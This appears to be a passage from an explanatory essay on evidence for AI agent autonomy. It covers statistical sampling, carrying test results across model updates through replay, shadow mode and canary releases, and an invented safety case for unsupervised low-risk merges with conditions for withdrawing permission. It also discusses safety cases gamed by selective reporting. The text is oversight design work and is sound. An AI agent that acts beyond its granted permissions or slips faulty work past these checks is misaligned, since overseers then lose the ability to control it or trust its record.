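Even 500 error-free cases would reveal little about rare reactions, because a reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. Physicians who review a prescription soon after the AI issues it also can't tell whether the treatment will work. Because all 500 patients have acne, the pilot provides almost no evidence about the AI's ability to treat anything else.

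A larger weekly sample is likely to reveal a new problem sooner. Suppose a physician checks 20 cases a week. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the sample would have a 64% chance of including an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. At an error rate of 1%, the chance would be 18% a week.

### Carrying evidence across a model update

Utah's stages count patients, but the count loses much of its value if the company replaces the AI model partway through. Engineering agents have this problem every few months, and car regulators face it too. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to a UN group on vehicle AI that authorities assess how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its models, so that they don't have to approve every model update again. But a well-run process can still produce a bad version, so somebody has to test each version as well.

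Suppose a team gives its agent 1,000 tasks a week, and the current version failed on 40 of the last 2,000. When a new model arrives, the team can reuse parts of that record in four ways.

Suppose a team gives the new version of an agent the 40 tasks that the old version failed. This checks for known faults but doesn't measure the agent's overall failure rate. Some of the original failures were probably bad luck, so the team should rerun both versions. If the new version completes 25 of the tasks, the old one might still complete 20 on a second attempt. The 40 tasks also can't reveal anything that the new version has become worse at.

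Replaying all 2,000 past tasks with the new version tests it on the same mix of work that the old version handled. Suppose the new version fails on 30 tasks, 15 of which the old version completed. The failure rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but the team should still read the 15 new failures, because the agent might have deleted a table in one of them. Tasks that depended on outside services or on a user's answers are hard to replay.

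In shadow mode, the old and new versions of an agent both receive each new task, but only the old version's work takes effect. Engineers can then compare the two on the current mix of work instead of last month's. This works well for pull requests, which reviewers can examine without merging, but less well for long tasks in which every command changes what the agent sees next, because the new version's commands have no real effects. Reviewers can save time by reading only the tasks on which the versions disagree, but they will miss the mistakes that both make.

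**Releasing to a small share of work.** In a canary release, the new version handles a small, randomly chosen share of tasks, say 5%, and its work takes effect. The old version handles the rest, and its record provides the failure rate to compare against. If there are 1,000 tasks a week and the new version fails on 5% of those it handles, the team should expect two or three failures in the first week, instead of the 50 expected in a full release. The team has a 92% chance of seeing at least one, if its checks catch every failure.

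| Method | What it preserves from the old record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning past failures | Known faults | New faults and the overall failure rate |
| Replaying past tasks | The mix of past work and the old results | Effects of changed tools, users and tasks |
| Shadow mode | The old version as a live comparison | What happens when the new version acts |
| Small release | The old failure rate as a baseline | Rare failures |

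A small release must grow to provide much evidence before the next update. At 5% of the work, an agent completes only 400 tasks in eight weeks, which would give an upper bound of 0.75% on its failure rate if none failed. If the team instead raises the share from 5% to 20% and then 50% in successive weeks, it has 750 results after three weeks, and the bound would be 0.4% if none failed. The team also needs a way to return to the old version, which may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

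These methods can justify more confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, which reduces the fresh evidence the team needs, as in Zhao and colleagues' driving example. None of them lets the team assume that the new version has the old version's failure rate.

### An illustrative safety case for low-risk merges

This safety case is an invented example. A team wants its agent to merge small changes to help pages and internal dashboards without a maintainer's approval. The overall claim is that version 7 will make a faulty change in at most 1% of these merges, and that none of the merges can alter customer data.

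| Smaller claim | Evidence | The team withdraws permission if |
|---|---|---|
| Only low-risk changes qualify | A program outside the agent's control checks which files each change touches. It blocked all 300 forbidden changes that engineers tried | A forbidden change gets through |
| Version 7 rarely makes faulty changes | Maintainers found no faults in 340 consecutive low-risk changes. In a separate test, they caught 45 of 50 planted faults | A weekly sample of 50 merges contains two faults, or the model changes |
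| A faulty merge does little harm | Neither the agent nor the dashboards can write to customer data. Engineers reversed 20 practice merges within ten minutes each | A reversal fails, or somebody changes the permissions |

If maintainers caught every fault, 300 clean changes would be enough for an upper bound of 1%. They caught 90% of the planted faults, so the team needs about 334. The 90% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 faults. If the maintainers' true rate is 78%, which those results don't rule out, the team needs about 385 clean changes and the evidence in the table is not enough.

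The weekly limit of two faults is a compromise between catching unreliable agents and penalizing reliable ones for bad luck. An agent that makes a faulty change 5% of the time would far exceed the claimed rate and have a 72% chance of losing its permission in any one week. An agent with a fault rate of 0.2% would have a 0.5% chance of losing it. The team might also require a minimum score on one of the Princeton measures, such as consistent outcomes over repeated runs.

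When the model changes, the agent goes back to supervised merging. If it makes 200 low-risk changes a week, maintainers need almost two weeks to review 340 of them. With a new model every eight weeks, that leaves about six weeks of unsupervised merging. At ten minutes per review, the team would avoid 200 hours of reviewing in those six weeks but spend 50 hours on the weekly samples. If the supplier changed the model every two weeks, the arrangement would save almost no time.

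### Safety cases written to justify a decision

A company that has already announced a release date may look for evidence that supports that date and stop when it has enough. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that, without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

A company can make a bad system look good by reporting only the favorable results, even if every result is genuine. An unsafe agent with a 5% chance of passing any one test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, and the company could base its safety case on that pass. Repeated attempts can similarly get a faulty output past an incomplete check.

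Choosing the test and the pass mark in advance brings the chance back to 5%, provided that the company reports the result either way. Setting the conditions for withdrawal in advance also helps, because a team that decides after an incident how many faults are too many will be tempted to choose a higher number.

Independent review is a more demanding remedy. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority examines the safety case and can run tests that the manufacturer did not choose. Consumer Reports also wants NHTSA to do an independent assessment or require one from outside experts. A reviewer can still miss a fault, especially if the company supplies most of the data. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

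The objection is a good reason to distrust a safety case that nobody outside the project has examined, but a weak one for going without a safety case. A company determined to release its product could still rely on a benchmark score alone, and critics would have less to examine. They can try to disprove a written claim that at most 1% of merges will be faulty. In a small engineering team, the reviewer could be someone from another project, as long as that person can choose additional tests and block the release.
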